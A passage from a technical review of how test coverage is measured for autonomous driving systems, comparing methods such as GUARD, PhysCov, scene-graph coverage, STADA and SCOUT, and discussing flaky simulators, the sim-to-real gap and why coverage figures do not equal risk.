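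To check this, the researchers ran tests on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values and recorded which ones failed. They then calculated

CID = average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest test in the method's results

The score measures coverage of critical scenarios, and lower is better. Measuring it requires a dense grid, which is possible here only because there are just three parameters. Sorokin and colleagues say this would probably be infeasible for larger systems.

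Random testing covered the failures better than a standard genetic search under the loosest of three definitions of failure, and equally well under the other two. In the same comparison on a system that reads handwritten digits, random testing did better under all three. Rewarding the genetic search for variety roughly halved the gap on average, but the search still didn't beat random testing.

An earlier study, *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), seems to contradict this. Its genetic algorithm found twice as many failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, as random testing did with the same test budget. The failures it found were also more diverse, measured by the average distance between pairs.

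But failures can be far apart on average and still leave a large gap. Suppose that a car fails whenever some parameter is between 0 and 10, and that each method finds four failures:

| Failures found at | Average distance between pairs | Average distance from any failing value to the nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 and 10 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 and 8.75 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The tests at the two ends are more diverse by the first measure, but nobody has tested anything in between, so both studies can be right.

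Random testing did well in the parking experiment because the failures weren't very rare. If only one scenario in a million causes a crash, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding one. In that case, a search that can use near misses to choose tests closer to a crash is much more useful.

Coverage is most useful after such a search, because it can show which kinds of scenarios remain untested. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, select the features that best separate safe from unsafe scenarios and use them to place each test on a two-dimensional map. The map shows empty regions that need more tests and the percentage of the feature space that the tests cover. However, the selection depends on tests already run. If motorcycles cause failures only at night and the suite has no night tests with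 motorcycles, the method may drop the feature that would have revealed the gap.

### Similar coverage, very different results

In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Tu, Suo and colleagues from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto tried to combine broad coverage with an efficient search. They tested a motion planner on ten simulated scenarios, such as cut-ins and merges, each with five parameters and a budget of 1,000 tests. The planner failed a test if it came within a metre of another road user.

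Their method, GUARD, uses the completed tests to predict the smallest gap μ at every point in the parameter space, along with the uncertainty σ of that prediction. The estimated probability of passing is

P(pass) = Φ((μ − 1) / σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If the predicted gap is 1.5 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, the probability of passing is 84%. GUARD labels a point "pass" or "fail" if the probability of that outcome is at least 70%, so this one counts as a pass. With a predicted gap of 1.1 m, the probability would be only 58%, and the point would remain "unknown".

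After an initial round of exploration, GUARD runs the test with the highest value of 0.5σ − |μ − 1|, where μ is the predicted result and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. This favours tests whose predicted result is uncertain or close to 1, the boundary between passing and failing.

Coverage here means the share of the parameter space labelled "pass" or "fail", including untested points. The researchers checked the labels against results from a fine grid.

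| Method | Coverage | Share of failing points labelled "fail" | Share of "pass" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four values per parameter | 88% | 25% | 19% |
| Pairwise | 92% | 24% | 18% |
| Three-way | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GUARD | 94% | 59% | 6% |

GUARD's coverage was only two percentage points higher than pairwise testing's, but it identified more than twice as much of the failing region. A coverage figure of this kind is not very informative unless the labels are accurate, because a method that labelled every point "pass" without running any tests would score 100%.

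The comparison is somewhat unfair to pairwise testing, which is mainly meant for choosing tests, not predicting the results of tests nobody has run. Tu and colleagues had to assume that untested points would give the same result as tests that shared a pair of values, so the table doesn't show how many failures the pairwise tests themselves triggered. Even GUARD missed 41% of the failing points, although there were only five parameters.

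The researchers also replaced GUARD's rule for choosing tests with three rules that target the worst failures. Coverage fell only to between 91% and 92%, and the share of failing points identified fell to between 49% and 52%. They suggest that the difference was small because the failing regions were small, so even the worst failures were close to the boundary. Searching for failures still produced a fairly good map in this experiment because the statistical model used every result to predict outcomes in the rest of the space.

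Such a map can also help developers compare two versions of a system. When Tu and colleagues made the planner more aggressive, the share of the space labelled "fail" rose from 18.5% to 24.0%. They could also find the region where only the new planner failed and take a test from it. In one such test, a truck changed lanes while other vehicles were joining from a slip road, and only the aggressive planner crashed.

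## Is coverage of what the vehicle sensed, did or had to obey a better guide?

Scenario lists describe the road as an engineer sees it, but two scenarios with different names may pose the same problem to the vehicle. A van cutting in on a slow motorway and a car parked in a city street could both leave the vehicle 12 metres of clear road ahead. A single scenario can also pose many different problems, because many situations are possible within it, as *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) points out.

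Which scenarios matter also depends on the vehicle. Ponn, Müller and Diermeyer (2020), in *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles*, simulated cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors and found significant differences between sensor configurations. They therefore recommend choosing scenarios separately for each system. Other researchers have measured coverage by what the vehicle sensed, which of its settings mattered, how it behaved or which driving rules applied during the tests.

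### PhysCov: the space the car can reach

Hildebrandt and colleagues based their criterion, PhysCov, on two ideas. Sensor readings give a spatial signature of the surroundings, and anything the vehicle can't physically reach from its current state is less relevant to its behaviour. The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction.
2. Use the vehicle's state and dynamics to work out the region it could reach.
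3. Remove the parts of that region that obstacles block.
4. Approximate the remaining shape with a few numbers, such as the lengths of lines drawn outwards from the vehicle. These numbers are the signature.
5. Compare the signature with those from earlier tests. A new one raises coverage.

In a simplified version with three lines, suppose a car at 50 km/h can reach 25 m ahead and 10 m to the front left and front right. The testers round each length down to a multiple of 5 m.

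| Scene | Sensor readings (left, ahead, right) | Within reach | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van cuts in on a slow motorway | 30, 12, 40 | 10, 12, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Car parked in a city street | 14, 13, 25 | 10, 13, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Van cuts in with another car alongside | 4, 7, 40 | 4, 7, 10 | 0, 5, 10 |

The motorway van and the parked car count as the same test, but the two cut-ins count as different ones. There are 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 possible signatures at this speed, so coverage is 2/54, or 4%. A lorry standing 60 m ahead would not change the signature unless the car were going fast enough to reach it. More lines describe the space better, but they take more computation and make the list of possible signatures much longer. Ten lines with five possible lengths each give almost 10 million signatures.

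Hildebrandt and colleagues tried PhysCov on driving systems in two simulators, HighwayEnv and BeamNG, and on real recordings from Waymo. They report a high correlation between PhysCov coverage and crashes found, but this is convincing only if it also appears among test suites of the same size.

The relationship may also come partly from how PhysCov works. A car can only hit something within its reach, and an empty road at a steady speed keeps giving the same signature. A test suite that often puts obstacles in the car's way will therefore tend to have both higher coverage and more crashes. That makes PhysCov useful for choosing tests, but counting close encounters might work nearly as well. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) also report a strong correlation between bugs found in simulation and their own measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage.

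PhysCov also ignores what the obstacles are. A child and a lamp post 12 m ahead can give the same signature, and so can a red light and a green one. It can't capture anything the sensors miss. Proma and Alexander (2023) give the example of a courier robot that detects two people but not the sheet of glass between them, and tries to drive through the gap. If the sensors can't detect the glass, the signature is the same as for an open gap.

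### Scenes as graphs

*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) introduced spatial semantic scene coverage, which keeps this kind of information. It converts sensor data into a scene graph, much like Mühlenstädt and Bause's traffic graphs. The nodes are things such as cars, cyclists and lanes, and the edges are relations such as "near", "to the left of" or "in". Scenes with the same graph count as one item, even if their images look different.

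Testers can also check whether a set of recordings includes the situation a requirement applies to. If the car must stop for pedestrians in its lane, they count the graphs with a pedestrian ahead of the car in its lane. If there are none, the recordings can't test the requirement, and testers know what to look for, which they can't learn from an uncovered neuron.

The length of the list depends on how much detail the graph records. Suppose there are at most two other vehicles, each of which can be ahead, behind, left or right, and either near or far. That gives 45 different graphs, or 153 if the graph also distinguishes cars from lorries. In *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues describe a program that makes scene graphs in the CARLA simulator and lets the user set this level of detail.

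The main evidence comes from camera-based driving in simulation, where scene graphs distinguished between classes of inputs that cause failures better than existing techniques did. One test can therefore more safely represent the others with the same graph.

Woodlief and colleagues also tried the method on public datasets and found shortcomings as well as promise. On a real road, the graph has to come from perception. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, Woodlief describes existing representations of the world as too inaccurate or incomplete to check requirements reliably. If perception misses a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the graph will too, and the scene will count as an empty road.

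### From a driving rule to a list of tests

A scene graph describes a single moment, but many driving rules concern a sequence of events. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates tests from such rules. Each rule has a precondition (when it applies) and a postcondition (what the car must then do). For overtaking a bicycle, the precondition is that the car is behind the bicycle at a safe distance and later in front of it. The postcondition is that the car keeps a safe distance until it has passed. A test can't show whether the car obeys this rule unless the car overtakes the bicycle.

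The researchers write the rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "next", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". STADA then works as follows:

1. It splits each "or" in the precondition into separate cases. "A vehicle to the left or behind" becomes left only, behind only, and both.
2. It turns each case into a graph whose edges also record when a relation must hold, for example at the start or eventually. It discards duplicates and contradictions, such as a vehicle that is both ahead and behind.
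3. It builds a starting scene that fits the graph and picks varied routes that should lead to the later relations.
4. It runs the simulation, slowing down or speeding up the other vehicles to keep them near the car.
5. It checks whether the precondition came true. If it did, testers can check whether the car obeyed the rule.

One rule applies once the car is in the same lane as a moving vehicle, behind it and too close to it. Just before the rule applies, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations. Four of these are physically possible. For example, the car may catch up with the vehicle ahead, or a vehicle may move into the car's lane just in front of it. A single test of the rule would cover only one of the four combinations.

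Saha and colleagues used eight rules based on Virginia's driving laws, plus a relaxed version of one of them. Together these have 15 physically possible cases. They tested two driving networks, TransFuser++ and InterFuser, in CARLA and compared STADA with three other methods. Two of these placed vehicles at random, one of them with ten times as many vehicles. The third, ScenicNL, used a language model to write scenarios from English descriptions.

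| Method | Cases covered with TransFuser++ | Cases covered with InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Random placement, ten times as many vehicles | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| ScenicNL | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| STADA | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

STADA's coverage was therefore 80%, against 33% for the best alternative. It overtook that alternative after 10 to 12 of its 80 simulations. STADA also led on two other measures. The first counts only cases in which exactly one condition changes, much like MC/DC for ordinary code. STADA covered 11 of these 13 cases, and the best alternative covered 5. The second counts rules whose precondition came true at least once. This happened for 7 of the 9 rules with STADA and 4 with the best alternative.

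The baselines were fairly weak, though. ScenicNL relied on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and produced working code for only three of the eight rules, so 44 of its 80 simulations were empty. A current model would probably do much better. Random placement wasn't aimed at the rules, while STADA was built to cover exactly the cases that the researchers counted. The researchers also don't report how often either network broke a rule. The results show that STADA produces relevant tests efficiently, but not that suites with higher rule coverage reveal more faults.

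No method covered the rule about overtaking in the opposite lane, because neither network had learned to do that and both stayed behind the slower vehicle. No method covered another rule that required two vehicles to be away from a junction at one moment and both at it in the "next", which means within 0.05 seconds in a simulation with 20 steps a second. When the researchers replaced "next" with "eventually", STADA covered the rule with both networks, so the original gap came from how someone had translated the rule into logic.

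### Which planner settings made a difference?

Many planners score each possible path by a weighted sum of things to avoid, such as risk, delay and discomfort, and choose the path with the lowest score. Even in a test with heavy traffic, one of those weights can have no effect on which path the planner chooses.

Laurent and colleagues proposed parameter coverage in 2023 to address this. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as exercising the variables that matter to the system's decisions across varied simulations. Testers change one parameter and run the scenario again. If the outcome changes, the scenario has covered that parameter.

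Suppose that a car comes up behind a slow cyclist, and that its planner has a weight of 2 for risk and 1 each for delay and discomfort:

| Option | Risk | Delay | Discomfort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Overtake | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 |

The planner overtakes. If the testers double the risk weight, the penalty for overtaking becomes 9 and the car stays behind, so this test covers the risk weight. Doubling either of the other weights doesn't change the decision, so coverage is 1/3. If the testers halve each weight instead, only the delay weight changes the decision, so coverage is again 1/3 but for a different weight. Coverage therefore depends on how far and in which direction the testers change each setting.

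The method can also require many simulation runs. A planner with 30 weights, each doubled and halved, needs 61 runs for one scenario. Simulators can give slightly different results on identical runs, so testers have to repeat each run to check that changing the weight caused the change in outcome. Running each one five times would bring the total to 305.

Unlike a scenario list, this method shows testers which of the planner's settings no test has covered. If no test covers the discomfort weight, for example, a badly wrong value could have gone unnoticed. Covering the weight doesn't show that its value is right, however. The method suits planners with a manageable number of meaningful settings. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has millions of weights, none of which stands for comfort or risk.

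### What the car and the pedestrians did

Testers can also group tests by how the car behaved. The method in *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) groups roads that produce similar behaviour and removes redundant ones. It then runs the rest in order of how likely they are to reveal a failure, meaning that the car leaves the road. Across 36 sets of tests, on systems including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, the first failure typically came 78 times sooner than when the roads were run in random order.

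The study also scores how early the failures appear, with 1 as the best score. The new order scored 0.9 and random order 0.2. On the usual version of this score, a random order averages at least 0.5, so either the baseline wasn't an ordinary shuffle or the researchers calculated the score differently. The new order depends on predicted failures as well as variety, so the gain isn't due to coverage alone.

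Behaviour coverage can instead measure what other road users do. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated a car on a straight 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians. He measured how many different situations arose and how many different actions the pedestrians took. He counted a test as "interesting" if a pedestrian entered the car's path but the car could still avoid a collision. He did not analyse whether the car actually avoided one.

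| How the pedestrians decide what to do | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Cross when the car is close | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Learn by trial and error (Q-learning) | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Plan ahead to get near the car without moving erratically | 14.1% | 37.0% |

The random pedestrians had by far the highest action coverage but produced the fewest interesting tests of these four. They moved in ways that real pedestrians rarely do, and each new movement raised coverage. Similarly, generators could raise neuron coverage by making images less natural.

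Each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, so pedestrians that quickly stepped in front of the car had less time to do anything else. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to them. Even so, a tester who selected the pedestrians with the highest action coverage would have picked the worst ones for testing the car.

### Labelling recordings cheaply

Measuring scenario coverage of recorded drives requires labels. Yildiz and colleagues, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, estimate that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one short scene. Their system, SCOUT, predicts the labels from numbers that the car's perception software has already calculated.

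They used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each and 68 types of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, from a large American study of human driving. A mostly automated program labelled 10,000 scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. This model labelled the other 80,000 scenes, and the researchers then trained the much smaller SCOUT to reproduce the larger model's labels.

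| | Vision-language model | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of reported conflicts that were real) | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Recall (share of real conflicts reported) | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Time per scene | 69.4 s | 7.3 s |

On one graphics processor, SCOUT would take about a week to label 80,000 scenes, while the larger model would take about two months and be only slightly more accurate. But a conflict counted as "real" if the mostly automated program reported it, so both models may have learned the program's mistakes.

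Two of the larger model's other results are hard to reconcile. It matched all 68 labels in 76.2% of scenes, but only 84.5% of individual labels. Both can be true only if it got an average of about 44 labels wrong in each remaining scene. The researchers probably calculated one of these figures in a way they don't explain.

Errors also affect coverage more than they affect average accuracy. Suppose the fleet has never met a certain type of conflict, but SCOUT wrongly detects it in one scene in a thousand. In 90,000 scenes, that would produce 90 false examples, and the conflict would count as covered. Testers can guard against this by manually checking a few examples of each rare type. Nuro also uses coverage to decide which scenes to create. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows an artificial scene made from a written description to fill a gap.

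### What has to be redone after a software update

A scenario list stays valid when developers change the software, although they have to rerun the tests. Coverage measures based on the vehicle's side of the test are less stable.

| Method | What an update can change |
|---|---|
| PhysCov | The car drives differently, so the same starting situation leads to different signatures |
| Scene graphs from the car's own perception | The same image may produce a different graph |
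| Rule coverage | The list stays the same, but the car may no longer do what a precondition requires |
| Parameter coverage | The list of settings, and which of them affect each test |
| SCOUT | The internal numbers it uses, so it may need retraining |

Developers who update their software every few weeks would have to repeat this work for each update. They also couldn't tell from a fall in coverage alone whether the tests had become worse or the car had become more cautious. If a new version never overtakes bicycles, it leaves the overtaking rule uncovered, even though it may be safer.

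Full coverage is also hard to define. Many of the 54 signatures in the three-line example may never occur on a real road, and nobody has a list of those that can. Testers can still use the number of new signatures to compare two suites, but not to tell how close they are to finishing. Rule coverage has a clearer list of what to cover, though someone still had to decide that only four of the seven ways to start following too closely were possible. The list also grows with the number of other vehicles allowed. With two relations to fill, one other vehicle gives 4 combinations, two give 16 and three give 64, before STADA removes duplicates and contradictions.

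An advantage of rule coverage is that every covered case comes with a requirement to check, but it is only as complete as the rules. The language that Saha and colleagues used can express 110 of the 114 relevant requirements in the Virginia traffic code. That code is for human drivers and doesn't list everything a driver might meet. Their simulations also used one map, at noon in clear weather, so even 100% coverage would have included no rain or darkness. Testers could repeat each case under different conditions from the ODD, but with four kinds of weather and four kinds of light, the 15 cases would become 240.

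## Does coverage reached in component tests and simulation carry over to the road?

STADA's 80% coverage of driving rules came from a simulator, and most neuron-coverage figures came from images, with no car driving in response to them. Such figures are relevant to road safety only if a car that passes a test would also behave correctly in the same situation on a real road. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption and found that it often fails.

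### From single images to a moving car

In a fixed-image test, a network processes a recorded series of images, and testers compare each output with the correct one. In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves the car, and the next image shows the view from its new position. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three steering networks in the PreScan simulator. They described each scenario by 32 properties, such as the weather and the type of road, and chose 90 scenarios that covered every pair of property values.

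In the fixed-image tests, a network failed a scenario if its steering was wrong by an average of 2.5° or more. In the closed-loop tests, it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Closed-loop failures, out of 90 | Missed by fixed-image tests | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 53% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 79% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 70% |

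In total, the fixed-image tests missed 150 of the 224 failures, or 67%. Pairwise coverage was 100% in both kinds of test, so it did not reflect this difference.

The main reason is that small errors accumulate. A car at 30 km/h that points 1° off course moves about 15 cm sideways every second, so it is a metre off after seven seconds. In a fixed recording, the next image shows the road from the correct position regardless of the network's output. In one scenario, a network's error was below 1° on every image, but in the closed loop the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The average error also does not include direction. It is 1° whether errors of that size alternate between left and right and largely cancel out, or are always to the left and take the car off the road.

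Each of these networks failed at least 80% of the closed-loop scenarios, so they were far from ready for the road. The share of failures missed might differ for a better network. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the fixed-image tests, which take fewer resources, would be enough. They found no rule that predicted agreement between the two kinds of test with more than 71% accuracy.

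The opposite disagreement, in which a network failed on fixed images but the car stayed close enough to the centre, occurred only twice. Both times the road was too short for the car to drift further. But these networks controlled the steering directly, whereas in an ADS with separate stages, later software can compensate for some perception errors.

A perception network's error rate on a fixed set of images does not show whether its misses are scattered or consecutive, which can matter on the road. Suppose a network processes ten images a second and misses a cyclist in 20 out of 200 images, a 10% error rate. If the misses are scattered, tracking software can fill in the cyclist's position for each missing tenth of a second, and the planner may never react to the gaps. If all 20 misses come in a row, the cyclist goes undetected for two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

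### One scenario, different verdicts

Closed-loop simulation avoids this problem, but its tests can be flaky, meaning that the verdict changes between identical runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes, including small variations in a neural network's computation time and delays in messages between programs.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, used 1,000 random tests in each of five setups and ran every test ten times. The exception was TransFuser, which had only 100 tests because it was slow. In four setups, they checked four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. In the fifth, they checked only lane keeping on an empty road.

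| Driving system and simulator | Tests whose verdict changed, by requirement |
|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in controller | 4% to 16% |
| Pylot (separate stages) in CARLA | 0% to 6% |
| TransFuser (one network) in CARLA | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, empty road | 1% |

With Pylot, one run per test found 19 violations of the safe-distance requirement, while ten runs per test found 66. The figures for CARLA's built-in controller are less reliable. One run per test found 203 lane violations and ten runs found 611, but the verdict changed for only 60 tests, which means a single run should have found over 500.

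Flaky tests may still be useful. Two researchers watched videos of 40 of them and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets disappeared. In most of the others, the runs differed slightly but all looked like normal driving. In one example, the car narrowly avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. A real car might also hit the bicycle only some of the time, so testers who discard flaky tests may be discarding the closest calls. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded them when building its dataset, though they made up only 1% to 5% of the tests.

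A simulator can also give repeatable results that are wrong. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive. But MetaDrive is simpler and leaves out some of the detail that can cause a failure.

Different simulators often give different results for the same scenario. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators. The only consistent finding about when the system failed was that failures were likely above 72 km/h. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran a lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed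 in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones. In one pair, the simple simulator gave the driving software the exact position of every obstacle, while the detailed one made it detect obstacles from simulated lidar. The two simulators gave the same verdict on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Both programs run on real research vehicles.

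Coverage reached in a simple simulator can be badly misleading. Six searches for dangerous cut-ins ran 3,675 tests in a simple simulator and found no failure that a detailed simulator confirmed. Six searches in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. A team that relied on the simple simulator could have covered more cut-ins and concluded that the car handled them all.

SimFusion is meant to save time by running a scenario in the simple simulator only when it predicts that the detailed one would give the same verdict. The researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator. Despite the predicted agreement, 20% of the emergency braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed in the detailed one.

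### A covered cell tested once

Even a 10% rate of wrong verdicts can undermine a coverage figure. The 16 motorway cut-in tests in the earlier example covered each of the 160 value pairs exactly once. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Each wrong verdict affects ten pairs that no other test covers.

Suppose a developer divides an ODD into 1,000 cells and tests each one once. The car really fails in 50 of them. Coverage is 100%, but on average the tests miss five of those 50 failures and report failures in 95 of the 950 safe cells. More than two-thirds of the reported failures are false alarms, so the developer will be tempted to rerun each failed test and accept a pass the second time.

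| Rule | Failing cells that pass, of 50 | Safe cells that fail, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Run each test once | 5 | 95 |
| Rerun failures and accept a second-time pass | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Run three times and take the majority | 1.4 | 27 |
| Run three times and fail the cell if any run fails | 0.05 | 257 |

Rerunning failed tests and accepting a pass the second time removes most false alarms but nearly doubles the number of real failures that go unnoticed. Running every test three times works much better but triples the testing time. But repetition helps only with random errors. If a simulator never reproduces the lidar problem that makes the car miss a pedestrian, the car will pass the test every time.

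### From a simulator to a physical vehicle

Two simulators can give the same result and both be wrong about the road. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two simulators and predicted failures better than either did alone. But it checked those predictions against a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a small-scale vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that such results don't show that when simulators match each other, they also match physical tests.

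A review of 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality found that many measure how closely one part of a simulation, such as the camera images or the model of the vehicle's motion, matches the real thing. Only 61 report more than one of four types of measurement: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Three report all four. This matters because more realistic images may not change how the car drives, while a small timing difference can change the test result if the car is close to its braking limit.

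Ul Haq and colleagues made one such comparison before their main experiment. They matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of a real recording with similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average steering error on the simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs. For Chauffeur, this was true of only 66% of pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images, so the simulator would have tended to produce false alarms. The real images were all from sunny weather, so the comparison doesn't test whether simulated snow or rain is equally realistic. Even a difference of less than 2.5° is enough to change many verdicts, because 2.5° was also the limit for failing.

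To compare test results from simulation and a physical vehicle, researchers have to run the same driving system through the same scenarios in both. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with two driving systems, using a small-scale vehicle with a real camera and lidar. They compared pure simulation, two combinations of real and virtual testing, and fully real driving. Crashing a small vehicle costs little, but they caution that the results don't automatically apply to full-size cars.

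They call for new benchmarks that pair simulated and physical tests and report how often the car passes both, fails both, fails only in simulation, and fails only in the physical test. A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement. If the results agree 90% of the time, the other 10% might all be false alarms, which waste engineers' time, or might all be cases where the car passed in simulation and failed on the road. The disagreement rates between simulators in the previous experiments can't replace these figures, because the more detailed simulator may itself be wrong.

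Some failures can't appear in a purely software simulation. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies. One expert said software simulation can't expose hardware failures or delays, which require tests with the real hardware or vehicle. The companies generally combined simulation with tests on closed tracks and public roads.

### Scenarios from generated worlds

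Some newer simulators use a world model, a neural network that generates what happens next in response to the car's actions. Testers can ask for "a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night" without building the scene by hand. But the network may produce a dry afternoon with no pedestrian, or a crash that happens only because the generated road has a gap in it. Neither should count as a test of the requested scene.

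Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose counting coverage at three stages. Requested coverage includes everything the testers asked for, and realised coverage includes only what actually happened. Valid coverage also requires the run to be usable as evidence:

valid coverage = (requested items with at least one valid run) / (all requested items)

If testers ask for ten kinds of situation, and eight occur but only five of those have a valid run, then realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 50%.

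WM-Cov sorts every run into one of these groups:

- **Valid.** The events are plausible and relevant to the driving system. The car may have failed, come close to failing or driven safely.
- **Duplicate.** The run repeats a failure that testers have already seen, so it counts only once when they measure the variety of failures.
- **Wrong conditions.** The simulator didn't produce what the testers requested.
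- **Artifact or otherwise invalid.** The outcome came from a defect in the generated scene, the map or the simulated physics.

Cui and colleagues applied these labels to 1,219 crashes and episodes of hard braking from TeraSim, a program that generates dangerous traffic in a conventional simulator. They classified 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous events and 690, or 57%, as artifacts. They then compared several rules for choosing 100 of the events.

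| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

The coverage formula in this table includes all selected events, valid or not. Selecting for the highest coverage therefore produced the best coverage figure, even though more than half of the selected events were unusable. WM-Cov's coverage was 1.4 percentage points lower, but its selection contained almost six times as many valid failures. WM-Cov had an advantage, though, because its selection formula already penalises events with a high artifact score. The result shows what testers can gain from good labels, but it doesn't show that these labels are good.

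In a check of 141 events, the labels separated artifacts from the rest perfectly, but exact agreement across all groups was only 41%, mainly because of disagreements over what counted as a duplicate. The researchers reviewed the labels themselves, so an independent check would be more convincing.

They also requested 360 runs from DriveArena, which generates camera images as the car drives. The requests covered two driving networks, six descriptions of conditions and runs of 5 or 7.5 seconds. Only 304 runs finished, and the other 56 ran partway. For one combination of network, conditions and length, the network gave no response in any of the 15 runs, yet that combination would count as covered if coverage were measured by requests. The researchers didn't independently check whether the images matched the requested conditions, so some of the 304 full runs may not have shown the requested rain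 or fog.

### Coverage and crashes on public roads

The experiments by Ul Haq, Amini, Sorokin, Cui and their colleagues compare tests with other tests. None compares a developer's coverage figure with its crash rate on public roads, so they can't show whether higher coverage goes with fewer crashes. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed use both collisions and scenario coverage to evaluate their systems, but still have trouble determining whether the evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough.

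Companies' coverage figures aren't directly comparable, but a single developer could use its own records to check whether coverage carries over to the road. For each road incident, engineers would determine whether the vehicle had already passed a test in the same cell. They would also need to know how much of the driving took place in covered cells.

Suppose 95% of the kilometres and 95% of the incidents were in covered cells. The incident rate would then be the same in covered and uncovered cells, so coverage would not have predicted where the car was safer. If covered cells had 95% of the kilometres but only 60% of the incidents, the rate per kilometre would be about 13 times higher in uncovered cells. That would be good evidence that coverage can identify where a vehicle is more likely to have an incident, although uncovered cells might also be more dangerous for any driver.

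## What does a coverage figure say about untested situations and rare failures?

A coverage figure counts common and rare situations equally. To get from coverage to risk, engineers also need each situation's exposure (how often it occurs) and the probability that the vehicle fails in it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, combine the two in a sum over all situations:

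risk = Σ (exposure of the situation × probability of failure in it)

The exposures add up to 1, so the result is the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario picked at random from its real driving. A coverage percentage includes neither exposure nor failure probability.

Suppose an ODD has 100 cells and the developer has tested 99 of them. In those 99, the vehicle fails once in ten million scenarios. The untested cell, perhaps a police officer directing traffic in the dark, makes up 0.1% of driving, and the vehicle fails there once in a hundred scenarios.

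| | Exposure | Failure probability | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 tested cells | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Untested cell | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |

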